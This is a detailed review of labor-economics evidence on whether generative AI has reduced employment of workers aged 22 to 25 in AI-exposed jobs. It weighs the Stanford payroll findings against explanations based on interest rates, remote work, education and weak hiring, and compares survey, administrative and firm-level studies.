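The table gives the gap in percentage points. The authors prefer the sample of firms with records since 2018 because it also covers the period well before ChatGPT.

| Control added | Firms with records since 2018 | Firms with records since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work offered in job postings | −15.2 | −18.5 |
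| Whether people can do the job from home | −17.3 | −17.1 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| Interest rates, remote work in postings and graduates together | −8.0 | −5.1 |

In both samples, the first four estimates are clearly different from zero and the last is not. With all three controls, the 95% confidence interval in the 2018 sample runs from about −19 to +3 points, which includes both zero and the full original gap.

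### Interest rates

The best-known case against AI as the cause is *Looking for the Ladder*, by Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, and Zanna Iscenko, who works on the same team. It argues that the main cause was the sharpest rise in interest rates in four decades. The conclusion suits Google, which sells AI, but that doesn't make it wrong.

Their main evidence is 238 million US job postings from September 2019 to August 2025. Postings for the most exposed quintile of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as interest rates began to rise and more than six months before ChatGPT's release. About 38% of workers in that quintile are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed quintile. The two economists consider these sectors especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

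They also explain why a general hiring slump would hit the youngest group hardest. If an occupation has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and firms hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year, it will end the year with no 22-year-olds, and the group aged 22 to 25 will have shrunk by a quarter. Every older group will be the same size as before, because younger workers will have aged into it.

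Stanford's Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen replied in February 2026 with *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, which used estimates by Zens and co-authors of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to interest rates. Occupations more exposed to AI are less sensitive to rates on average, with a correlation of about −0.33. Construction work, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. The paper also split occupations at the median for rate sensitivity, and in both halves young workers' employment fell more than average in the most AI-exposed jobs. Controlling for rate sensitivity leaves the gap almost unchanged, as the table shows.

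Both sides cite the same study by Zens and co-authors. Iscenko and Curto Millet rely on its finding that monetary policy affects workers in easily automated tasks more, but the tasks that older machines and software could automate are not necessarily the ones that suit a language model. The study has limits as evidence for the Stanford researchers too, because its estimates cover broader occupations than the AI scores and combine all ages. The estimates come from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, so they may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which uses household survey data, also could not exclude monetary policy as a cause, because its measure of rate sensitivity was too weak.

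The persistence of the decline is better evidence against interest rates as the cause than any of these controls. Suppose firms normally hire 100 people aged 22 each year, so that 400 of their workers are between 22 and 25. If they hire only 80 a year for two years and then return to 100, the group falls to 360, stays there for two more years and then recovers. A temporary slump in hiring can therefore keep the group smaller for years, but the group stops shrinking once hiring recovers. Rates stopped rising in 2023, yet the decline among young workers in exposed jobs got steeper after April 2024. Higher rates may well have started the decline, but they would not explain the last two years on their own.

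### When the decline began

Timing is also the main problem with the AI explanation. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that for software developers and customer service workers, almost half of the decline reported in the original Canaries paper had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had first let other companies build ChatGPT into their software that March, and it didn't release the business version, with its promises about data security, until August. Few large firms could have reorganized their work around AI by June. In a Census Bureau survey at the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services within six months. The survey's wording probably missed employees who used chatbots on their own, but such use seems unlikely to have led firms to stop hiring so quickly.

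Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede much of this. In their February reply, they find that with firm-level controls the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and they attribute earlier declines at least partly to other factors. Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal reach a similar view in *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. They argue that by 2024 AI had improved and spread enough to make a direct effect more plausible. Brynjolfsson is a senior fellow at the same institute, so the brief isn't a fully outside opinion.

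The 2024 date is imprecise. A slowly growing gap becomes statistically significant when it exceeds the margin of error, so a larger sample could have produced an earlier date. The date also comes from the November 2025 estimates, and the estimate for the most exposed quintile has since shrunk by more than half.

The dashboard's charts count from November 2022, so they include some decline that came too early to blame on AI. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs fell by about 12% between that month and April 2026. Lichtenberg reports a decline of 2.8% a year for the period to April 2024, and a rough calculation at that rate puts about 3 points of the 12% fall before the end of 2023. A chart that started in January 2024 would still show a fall of more than 9%.

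Most of the decline happened after AI became a plausible cause. But the dashboard's line marking ChatGPT's release suggests a turning point that the estimates with firm-level controls don't show. It would help if the dashboard also marked the first interest rate increase and let readers choose the base month.

### Remote work

Remote work is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from AI because it affects largely the same occupations. Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue in *The Broken Ladder* that it makes beginners less attractive to hire. Juniors take up some of their seniors' time, and firms accept this partly because juniors learn and eventually become seniors. They say working from home makes supervision harder and learning slower, so firms shift toward people who already know the job. They cite research in which software engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18.3%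 more feedback on their work, with the largest gains in quality among younger and newer staff.

They use two datasets from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for 2017 to 2025. One covers 243 million new hires, mostly from LinkedIn profiles, and they use it to calculate the share of hires that went to juniors. The other covers 407 million online job postings, and they use it to calculate the share of postings that asked for no more than three years' experience. They measure AI exposure with the same scores that Stanford uses. They measure an occupation's exposure to remote work as the share of its postings in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least some work from home.

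Across 683 occupations, the two exposure rankings have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers are near the top of both, and janitors near the bottom. The authors therefore estimate the two effects both separately and together. In simplified form, the joint regression is

y_{i,t} = β_AI (AI_i × Post_t) + β_R (Remote_i × Post_t) + α_i + δ_t + ε_{i,t}

Here y is the junior share of new hires at time t in group i, such as one occupation in one state. AI and Remote are the two exposure scores, measured in standard deviations. Post equals 1 from 2023 onward and 0 in the base period. The α terms control for lasting differences between groups, the δ terms control for changes over time that all occupations share, and ε is the error.

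Leaving out one of the two exposures can produce a false result. Suppose that AI has no effect and that each additional standard deviation of remote-work exposure lowers the junior share by 2.5 points. Because the two scores have a correlation of 0.77, a regression with AI exposure alone would show AI lowering the share by about 0.77 × 2.5, or 1.9 points.

Lambert and Schindler find that exposure to AI and exposure to remote work, considered separately, each predict a fall in the junior share of about 5 points by 2025 for a two-standard-deviation difference in exposure. When they include both, the remote-work effect barely changes, while the AI effect shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero.

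They also look at what firms did, not only at exposure scores. Firms that advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer juniors than other firms with similar exposure to both remote work and AI. The researchers had no equally broad measure of which firms had adopted AI, so they couldn't run the same test for AI. They don't rule out large effects of AI, and their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

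Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different answer from payroll data. The gap they find in young workers' employment shrinks by less than 3 points when they control for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work. It also appears among jobs that people can't do from home, including some that are fairly exposed to AI, such as bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists. When the Stanford team repeats the joint regression with ADP data, AI exposure predicts the decline but remote work doesn't. The table scales their 2025 estimates to two standard deviations.

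| Change in the junior share of new hires by 2025, in points | Lambert and Schindler | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, ADP data |
|---|---|---|
| AI exposure alone | About −5 | −2.1 |
| Remote work alone | About −5 | −0.6 |
| AI exposure, controlling for remote work | Much smaller, often indistinguishable from zero | −3.0 |
| Remote work, controlling for AI exposure | Little changed | +1.2 |

The Stanford researchers attribute the disagreement to the samples, since the two regressions have the same form. But they acknowledge in a footnote that the outcomes also differ. Lambert and Schindler identify juniors by job title and work history, while the ADP version uses age. A 35-year-old who changes careers and takes an entry-level job is therefore a junior in Lambert and Schindler's study but not in the ADP version.

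The ADP result also has a weakness. In 2018, long before ChatGPT, the joint estimate for AI exposure was 1.2 points below its 2019 level, about the same as in 2022. Differences of that size can evidently arise without generative AI, although the 3.0-point difference in 2025 is much larger.

Evidence from job postings is also inconclusive. Iscenko and Curto Millet find that junior and senior postings in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel, while Lambert and Schindler find a shift away from postings open to beginners. Both teams use data from the company Lightcast, but the first measures seniority by Lightcast's own labels and the second by the years of experience employers ask for.

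The effects of remote work and AI may also be linked. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic split junior jobs into separate, machine-readable tasks. If so, controlling for remote work would also remove some of AI's effect. Deming uses a chart from Lambert and Schindler to date the fall in junior hiring to early 2022, but their text puts the downward break in late 2022.

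### Over-hiring in technology

The pandemic hiring spree in technology could explain why the industry employs fewer young programmers now. *Did the Canaries Just Die*, an article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, raises the related concern that 2022 is a poor base year because the industry was still readjusting.

To test whether a correction after over-hiring in technology explains the gap, Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology jobs and firms. The gap between the most and least exposed young workers is 19.3 points overall, 19.0 without computer occupations, and 16.6 without firms in the information sector or computer systems design. Technology therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap. These results also count against another explanation, that a 2022 tax change discouraged software hiring by ending the immediate deduction of research costs.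 The tests don't address over-hiring at banks or consulting firms, for example, but such a correction should have ended by now.

### The pandemic and earlier trends

In November 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues wrote that AI exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before ChatGPT, including during the pandemic, but in August 2026 they reported that it had. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, probably because office work could continue during lockdowns. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure.

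The first 13 points of that fall brought the exposed jobs back to their earlier relative position by November 2022, and the other 17 took them below it. The paper argues that if the decline were only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped at the old level. Instead it continued for more than three years.

This is a good argument against a simple return to normal, but the speed of the fall weakens the case that ChatGPT's release was a turning point. On average, exposed jobs lost ground no faster after the release than before it. They fell 13 points in the roughly two and a half years before it, or more than 5 points a year, and 17 points in the little over three and a half years after it, or slightly less than 5 points a year. One cause may have replaced another around the time of the release, but a single slow-moving cause would also fit the pattern.

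### Education

The control for education undermines the AI explanation the most. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a weak market for graduates would look much like an effect of AI. The pandemic may also have left recent students with weaker skills, making employers more reluctant to hire them. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation removes about half of the gap in the sample that starts in 2018 and more than two-thirds in the one that starts in 2021.

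The difference between age groups also shrinks. In the 2018 sample, the gap is 13 points larger for workers aged 22 to 25 than for those aged 26 to 30. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, it is less than 5 points larger, and the 2021 sample gives almost the same result.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that education may be part of how AI affects employment rather than a separate cause. If AI mainly replaces codified knowledge, controlling for degrees will hide some of its effect. They therefore treat the estimates with and without the control as the ends of a range. This is reasonable, but it means the data can't show where in that range the true effect lies.

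High- and low-exposure graduate jobs are also hard to compare, because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, young workers' employment fell overall and differed little by exposure. In occupations where no more than 30% have degrees, it grew in the least exposed and fell in the most exposed. This difference is hard to explain by a weak market for graduates. But many exposed jobs that don't need a degree are clerical, and ordinary office software was reducing the need for clerks long before ChatGPT.

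### Weak hiring everywhere

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that young people's troubles are a feature of the "low-hire, low-fire" job market, according to Lichtenberg. The payroll data also show this kind of market.

Weak hiring explains why newcomers are doing worse than people who already have jobs, but not why young workers' employment grew in less exposed occupations while it fell in more exposed ones. Slok's account needs another cause for that difference, such as the later age at which people enter exposed jobs or a weaker market for graduates. His account fits the most recent figures better than the earlier ones. Young workers' employment in the least exposed jobs grew by an average of 2% a year from November 2022 to April 2026, but Richardson's figures show no growth over the year to July 2026.

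### How much depends on the choice of firms

In November 2025, the within-firm estimates were the best answer Brynjolfsson and colleagues had to most rival explanations. In August 2026, they said that after improvements to their data processing, these estimates were still "directionally consistent" but had become "more sensitive to specification choices". They acknowledged that this raises legitimate questions about how much of the pattern AI caused.

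One such choice is which firms to include. The looser rule includes any firm with at least one young worker every month and at least one in each exposure quintile at some point. The stricter rules require ten young workers every month and a minimum number of worker-months in each quintile (one person employed for a year counts as 12). The table shows the change for workers aged 22 to 25 by June 2026, in log points, relative to the least exposed quintile.

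| Firms included | Most exposed quintile | Second most exposed quintile |
|---|---|---|
| Looser rule | −6.8 | −11.3 |
| Stricter rule, at least 10 worker-months | −7 | −11 |
| Stricter rule, at least 50 worker-months | −6 | −12 |
| Stricter rule, at least 100 worker-months | −5.3 | −12.8 |

The estimates for the most exposed quintile are similar in size, but their precision varies. The decline is statistically significant under the looser rule but not under the two strictest, so a researcher could report either an effect or no clear effect from the same records.

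The order of the quintiles also fits the AI explanation poorly. If exposure to AI caused the decline, the most exposed quintile should have lost the most, but with firm controls the second most exposed lost more under every rule. Without firm controls, the most exposed quintile did slightly worse. This suggests that more of its decline comes from firms that did badly as a whole, though AI may be one reason some of them did badly.

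### What favors an AI effect

Brynjolfsson and colleagues rely most on three patterns. The gap is concentrated among the young, it is larger where people use AI to automate tasks, and it has kept widening since interest rates peaked.

The age pattern is the least useful evidence for telling the explanations apart, because on its own it fits nearly every alternative to AI. Remote work would also hurt beginners most, since they need the most supervision, and a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group because workers who age out of it aren't replaced. The researchers say, fairly, that interest rates, education and remote work don't predict the age pattern together with the link to automation.

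The gap's continued widening is more informative because it is strong evidence against temporary causes such as interest rates and over-hiring. It isn't evidence against remote work, which has lasted, or disrupted schooling, whose effects could follow students into the job market for years. The researchers name both as plausible contributors alongside AI.

The link with automation is the best evidence that AI caused the gap, because none of the other explanations obviously predicts it. Higher interest rates give firms no particular reason to stop hiring in occupations where people hand whole tasks to Claude rather than in those where they work with it on tasks. Remote work could produce some of the same pattern if jobs that are easy to hand over to AI are also easy to do remotely. The regression behind this finding doesn't control for remote work or education, and the finding would be much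 stronger if it held with both controls added.

A newer comparison groups states by how much their residents use Claude, relative to the size of the labor force. Employment of young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI has fallen furthest, by about 19%, in the states with the highest use, and least in the states with the lowest. AI would produce this pattern, but so could remote work or a technology slump, because states with heavy Claude use probably also have more technology firms and more people working from home.

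## Evidence from national surveys, government records and job postings

ADP's records can't show whether young workers' employment has also weakened at employers outside the payroll sample. Economists have looked for evidence in government records, household surveys, online résumés and job postings. US government records show a drop in early-career hiring much like the one in the payroll data. Household surveys show no unusual rise in unemployment, and studies of firms that have adopted AI have produced conflicting results. Much of this disagreement comes from the studies measuring different things.

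### Government employment records

The closest match to the payroll results comes from a Census Bureau working paper, *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026). Tucker follows workers aged 22 to 24 using administrative records that link American workers to their employers, whichever payroll provider the employer uses. The records don't include occupations, so Tucker compares combinations of industry and state by their exposure to AI.

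After regression adjustments, employment in the age group fell by 12% in the most exposed fifth of these combinations over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release. It was stable in less exposed industries. A few sectors dominate the most exposed fifth, but the link between exposure and weaker early-career employment appears in most of the economy.

The 12% isn't directly comparable with the lab's 19%. It runs only to mid-2025, when the lab's measure was about 15%, and it groups workers by industry. This mixes exposed jobs with unexposed ones, such as a bank's tellers with its security guards, which should make the gap look smaller. Tucker's result is therefore good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to ADP's clients, but it doesn't explain why the American Community Survey shows a much smaller gap than ADP's data.

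Fewer hires account for most of the decline, as in the payroll data. Tucker also finds that the hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but the number of hires can still be lower after the rate recovers, because the rate is hires divided by the number of people employed. If an industry with 1,000 young workers hires 100 in a quarter, the rate is 10%. If employment later drops to 880 and the industry hires 88, the rate is still 10%, even though 12 fewer people were hired.

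The evidence on when the decline began is mixed. In Tucker's event studies, hires drop as soon as ChatGPT appears. Tucker also uses a triple difference, which brings in older workers as a further comparison:

(change for young workers in exposed industries − change for young workers in other industries) − (the same difference for older workers)

For example, if young workers' employment falls by 10% in exposed industries and 2% elsewhere, while older workers' employment falls by 3% and 1%, the gap between industries is −8 percentage points for young workers and −2 for older workers. The triple difference is the first gap minus the second, or −6 points. This removes the effect of anything that hurts young and older workers in an exposed industry equally. The triple-difference estimates give some evidence that trends in employment, hiring and departures had already shifted around the start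 of the pandemic. But two narrower measures, job gains for young workers and hires that replace people who have left, still drop abruptly at ChatGPT's release.

An abrupt drop fits the timing of the release but not firms' slower adoption of AI. Employers may have held back on hiring in anticipation of AI, or something else may have changed around the same time. Tucker discusses remote work and rising education levels in exposed occupations as possible causes. Interest rates seem to matter less. Monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young workers' employment through mid-2025, but Tucker finds no evidence that it explains the rapid fall in hires.

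Government records also show what happens to new graduates. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, score college majors rather than jobs for AI exposure. Each major's score is the weighted average of the scores of the occupations its graduates typically entered before ChatGPT. If 60% of a major's graduates became programmers, with a score of 0.8, and 40% became teachers, with a score of 0.4, the major would score 0.64. This method counts graduates under their major even if they never find an exposed job, whereas the payroll data leave them out of the exposed group.

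In the most exposed tenth of majors, graduates' likelihood of initial employment fell by five percentage points and their initial earnings fell by 13%, according to the Census Bureau's summary of the paper. The drop in earnings is about as large as the drop from graduating into a severe recession. Roughly half of it comes from lower earnings within the sectors that employ these graduates, and the rest from a shift into lower-paying sectors such as restaurants and retail. The effects weaken with time since graduation but remain substantial for the most exposed majors.

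This is compatible with the payroll finding that base pay has hardly moved, because ADP's records cover only the pay of people who hold exposed jobs, while the graduate records also include people who wanted such jobs but work elsewhere, such as in restaurants. Computer science is probably among the most exposed majors. If so, the study can't easily separate the effects of AI from those of a slump in technology hiring.

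Layoffs may play a larger part in some places than the payroll data suggest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite Hyman and co-authors, who studied unemployment insurance claims in California and found suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers exposed to AI.

### Household surveys

In household surveys, people report whether they have a job or want one, so the data also cover those who have never been on a payroll. In August 2025, the month the Canaries paper came out, *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. The paper, published by the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a Washington think tank, used the CPS to compare unemployment among workers more and less exposed to AI. According to *AI and jobs, again*, a post on the economist Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, it found no detectable difference on three of five exposure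 measures, including the one Eckhardt and Goldschlag preferred. On the other two, the difference was only 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points.

The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) has extended the comparison to 2026. Since 2022, the unemployment rate has risen by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 percentage points among the least exposed.

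The two studies conflict less than many readers thought. Eckhardt and Goldschlag's main comparison covers all ages, and the payroll data don't show widespread job losses across all ages either. A separate 2025 paper by Chandar, who co-wrote the Canaries paper, also found no widespread decline in exposed jobs. Many readers still took the two studies as rivals. In *The Evidence That AI Is Destroying Jobs For Young People Just Got Stronger*, the journalist Derek Thompson wrote that he had considered the debate settled, with AI probably not to blame, until he saw the payroll paper.

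The choice of exposure measure doesn't explain the difference. Eckhardt and Goldschlag prefer an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried that index and four other measures on the payroll data, employment of the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations still fell by 10% to 13%.

Unemployment is also a poor measure of a problem that consists mainly of people not getting hired. The CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked has no recorded occupation and is left out of any comparison by AI exposure. The official definition also requires a person to have looked for work in the previous four weeks. If 90 of 100 young people work and 10 are looking, the unemployment rate is 10%. If five of the ten stop looking, the rate falls to 5 out of 95, or 5.3%, although nobody has found a job. EIG's *AI and Young-adult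 Jobs* similarly warns against focusing on unemployment alone for recent graduates when labor force participation is changing too.

### What a small sample can detect

The Current Population Survey (CPS) covers about 100,000 people at a time, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. Among them, Brynjolfsson and colleagues count only 30 to 63 customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 in any month, and 17 to 41 home health aides of that age.

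A rough formula gives the smallest percentage change in such a group that researchers could tell apart from chance when they compare two periods:

smallest visible change ≈ 2 × √(2 ÷ n)

Here n is the number of different people from the group whom the survey reaches in each period.

| People reached in each period | Smallest visible change |
|---|---|
| 45 | 42% |
| 135 | 24% |
| 800 | 10% |

In a typical month, the survey includes about 45 young customer service representatives. It interviews the same households several times, so a full year of data contains perhaps three times as many different people as a single month, not twelve times as many. Even with a year's data, employment in the group would have to change by about 25% to stand out from sampling error. The margin-of-error formula also ignores the survey's weights, which tend to make the true margin larger.

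Combining many exposed occupations makes the sample larger and the estimates more precise, but the CPS is still much better at ruling out a collapse than at measuring a 10% decline. It also goes further back than the ADP data, which is partly why the Dallas Fed chose it for a study of young workers.

### Graduates in the summer of 2026

The most recent test looks at graduates as a whole, so it can include people without an occupation. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, use the CPS to follow people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who have left school. They focus on June, July and August, when unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher than during the rest of the year. They suggest that 2026 may be the first year enough workplaces used AI for its effects on graduates to show up.

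Young graduates' unemployment rose in June 2026 and then began to drift down, as in earlier years. It didn't rise significantly compared with the previous four years, or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu then added people who say they want a job but aren't looking for one, whom they call the "sidelined unemployed". Including them raises the graduates' rate by nearly two percentage points, but there is still no significant increase in 2026.

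This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in the job market for new graduates. It's weaker evidence against a slow decline, because part of the decline would already have happened by the earlier summers. If graduates' unemployment rate had risen by half a percentage point a year since 2022, in 2026 it would be 2 points above its 2022 level but only 1.25 points above the average of the previous four summers.

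A survey could easily miss a difference of that size. If about 8% of these graduates were unemployed, the rate would have to exceed the earlier average by about 1.9 percentage points to stand out from chance in an illustrative sample of 1,000 graduates each summer, or by about 1.4 points in a sample of 2,000. The payroll data give little reason to expect a bigger jump. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the ADP sample has fallen by about 2% since 2022, which would raise unemployment by roughly 2 points if everyone affected kept looking for work.

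Fairlie and Wu find some evidence linking graduates' unemployment in 2026 to how easily people can do an occupation's work remotely, which gives some support to the remote-work explanation.

New graduates' unemployment rose 1.6 points in three years, to 5.6% in early 2026, according to SIEPR. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* compares several possible causes of rising youth unemployment, including a general fall in demand for labor and a growing demand for AI jobs. Its economists, Rodgers and Kassens, attribute roughly a third of the rise in unemployment at ages 18 to 24 to the demand for AI skills, Higher Ed Dive reports. This doesn't establish that AI is replacing beginners, because the study measures how closely the trends move together, and an employer who advertises for AI skills isn't necessarily using AI to do beginners' work.

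EPI's *Class of 2026* (2026) finds that the share of graduates working in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly over three years. It should have risen more if many graduates had settled for lesser jobs. The larger shift that Orr and colleagues found could still be real, since they report it for the most exposed tenth of majors.

### Firms that adopt AI

Some researchers compare firms that have adopted AI with firms that haven't, to measure AI's effects more directly than exposure scores can. ADP's records don't allow this comparison because they are anonymous.

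Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger follow 285,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They use résumés to track junior and senior staff, and job postings to identify firms that have adopted generative AI. A firm counts as an adopter if it has advertised for at least one "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,599 firms had done so. They make up 3.7% of the sample but 17.3% of its jobs, so the average adopter is more than five times as large as the average non-adopter.

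Until 2022, junior employment followed parallel paths at adopters and other firms. From the first quarter of 2023, it fell sharply at adopters relative to other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The fall was concentrated in jobs exposed to AI and came from slower hiring, not from more departures or promotions. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, the study also found that tasks AI can do are increasingly disappearing from junior job postings within the same occupations.

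These results resemble the Canaries pattern, but they are based on a sign that firms actually adopted AI rather than on exposure to it. Timing is again a problem, because a firm that first advertised for an integrator in 2024 counts as an adopter in the main comparison even though it may have made little use of AI in early 2023. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger therefore also run an analysis that uses differences in when firms adopted, and the results support their main finding. But a firm might start hiring AI specialists and stop hiring juniors for the same underlying reason, such as an effort to cut costs, and better dates wouldn't fully rule that out.

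Other studies of firms that adopted AI have found more positive results. SIEPR cites research by Kharazian, Simon and Stevens for Ramp, a company that manages business expenses. At firms that bought AI products, employment grew by 10% over the next two years, mostly because of the firms that spent the most per employee. However, Ramp's clients are disproportionately technology companies, and growing firms may be more likely to buy AI. The figure also covers staff of all ages, so these firms could still have hired fewer junior workers.

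Job postings show little damage either. SIEPR reports that Liu and Webber, writing for the Federal Reserve, found no evidence that adopting AI reduces a firm's postings. In the year to July 2026, postings for software developers grew faster than those for other occupations. However, postings don't always result in hires, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that generative AI can lead employers to post more jobs with less intention of filling them.

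In a Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their employment. These were mostly large firms and firms that used AI to take over workers' tasks. Decreases were more common among firms that had built AI into more of their business functions or invested more in running it. After the researchers accounted for these factors, individual workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link to decreases. The 2% figure may be too low, because a firm that leaves an entry-level position empty may not count that as a decrease caused by AI.

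### Other countries

Evidence from Denmark most directly challenges the AI explanation. Humlum and Vestergaard link data on workers' use of AI to their employers and find the same age pattern as the Canaries paper. But the changes at individual firms are unrelated to whether the firm encourages its staff to use AI, as the Stanford Digital Economy Lab acknowledges in its research note. According to SIEPR, Danish workers have reorganized their tasks and time around AI, with no effect yet on employment, hours or earnings.

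If young workers fare equally badly at firms that encourage AI use and firms that don't, something other than AI may be the cause. But this finding isn't decisive, because employees can use chatbots without encouragement, and encouraging them is a much smaller step than hiring someone to build AI into the firm's operations. The Census Bureau's survey suggests that this difference matters, since job cuts were associated with deeper adoption. The Danish study and Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's study of American firms may therefore have different results partly because they define adoption differently.

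Data from the United Kingdom look more like the American payroll records. SIEPR cites a study by Klein Teeselink that found negative effects on the hiring of young workers there in jobs exposed to AI.

### Why the studies disagree

In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) call the effects on the labor market so far "small and somewhat mixed". They see some effect on early-career workers and some narrow occupations, and expect most of the transition to come later. They finished most of their analysis in June 2026, before Fairlie and Wu's summer data existed. Their description still fits the evidence, but mixed results don't mean that some of the studies must be wrong.

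In an invented region, 1,000 young people and 9,000 older ones work in exposed jobs. Another 900 young people work in other jobs, and 100 are unemployed. Firms then hire fewer beginners, and the number of young people in exposed jobs falls by 110. Sixty more young people work in other jobs, 20 more are unemployed, and 30 go back to school. Meanwhile, employment of older workers in exposed jobs grows by 5%.

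| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers in exposed jobs | 1,000 | 890 | −11% |
| Workers of all ages in exposed jobs | 10,000 | 10,340 | +3.4% |
| Young people hired into exposed jobs in a year | 400 | 356 | −11% |
| Those hires as a share of young workers in exposed jobs | 40% | 40% | None |
| Unemployment rate of young people | 5.0% | 6.1% | +1.1 points |

Researchers using different data could report different results and all be right. One with payroll data for young workers would report a marked decline in employment, while one who looked at all ages would report growth. Another with a small household survey might find no significant change in unemployment, because most people who missed out on an AI-exposed job aren't unemployed.

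Industries can likewise grow while hiring fewer beginners. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, Johnston and Makridis's *AI, Output, and Employment* (2026) uses American data through 2024 and finds that employment rose more in sectors with greater exposure to AI. Tucker also compares industries but follows only workers aged 22 to 24, and finds a decline. If AI lets a sector produce more and sell it at lower prices, the sector may need fewer beginners but a larger number of experienced workers.

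Studies of exposure and studies of adoption also compare different groups. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* points out that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on current use. A Census Bureau working paper from September 2026, *AI Exposure and Adoption Among U.S. Firms*, tests how well exposure predicts adoption by combining 14 exposure measures with survey answers about whether firms use AI. Firms with exposure one standard deviation higher are 4 to 11 percentage points more likely to have adopted AI, depending on the measure. Among firms in the same detailed industry and year, the difference is 1 to 8 points. Exposure helps predict adoption but explains only a modest share of the variation in it.

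Comparing firms that adopt AI with other firms can even suggest the opposite of AI's total effect on employment, because firms compete. Suppose two translation agencies employ 100 translators each. One adopts AI, cuts its prices, wins customers from the other and grows to 110 employees, while its rival shrinks to 70. A study comparing the two firms would associate AI with employment growth, while a study of translators as an exposed occupation would show that employment fell by 10%, from 200 to 180.

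## Other public trackers of AI and jobs

Most of the studies in the previous section stop at a fixed date. Several other groups regularly publish figures on AI and jobs, as Stanford and ADP do, using household surveys, unemployment claims, job postings, layoff announcements or records of AI use.

A tracker can work well and still show no effect of AI on jobs for years. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff guide to public indicators, puts labor market outcomes at the end of a sequence. AI first gets better and cheaper, then firms invest in it and adopt it, and only then do productivity and employment change enough to show up in national data.

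### Yale's measure of the occupational mix

The best-known alternative to the Canaries Dashboard comes from the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center. Martha Gimbel, Molly Kinder, Joshua Kendall and Maddie Lee released the tracker's first report on October 1, 2025, according to Datamation's *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds* (2025). They use the monthly CPS, so their results cover public schools, government offices and small businesses that are mostly missing from ADP's records.

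Their main measure is a dissimilarity index, which shows how much the mix of occupations has changed since a starting date:

D = ½ × Σ |occupation's share of workers now − its share at the start|

In an invented economy, clerks fall from 30% of workers to 26%, programmers rise from 25% to 27%, nurses rise from 20% to 22%, and drivers stay at 25%. The changes add up to 8 percentage points. D is half of that, or 4, because each switch counts twice, once in the occupation a worker leaves and once in the one the worker joins. So 4% of workers would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

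The index rises whatever the cause of the change, so an aging population that needs more nurses raises it just as AI would. The Yale team therefore compares the pace of change since ChatGPT's release with the pace after computers and the internet arrived. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, an account of the first report, reports that the recent pace is only marginally faster than in those earlier periods. The faster change also began before ChatGPT came out.

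Sampling error can also push the index up, because the formula ignores whether each group's share rose or fell, so errors can't cancel. Suppose a survey reaches 50,000 workers in each of two periods and the true mix doesn't change. D would still average about 1 point with 20 equally large occupational groups, and more than 5 with 500 small ones. Averaging several months reduces this error. Comparing the index with earlier periods also removes much of it, but only if the samples are about the same size. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, notes that the CPS response rate has fallen over the past decade, so a slightly faster pace could partly be noise.

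The Yale team also tracks the share of workers in jobs with high, medium and low AI exposure. These shares barely changed over the first 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs did not grow either, which it would have done if AI were putting many people out of work.

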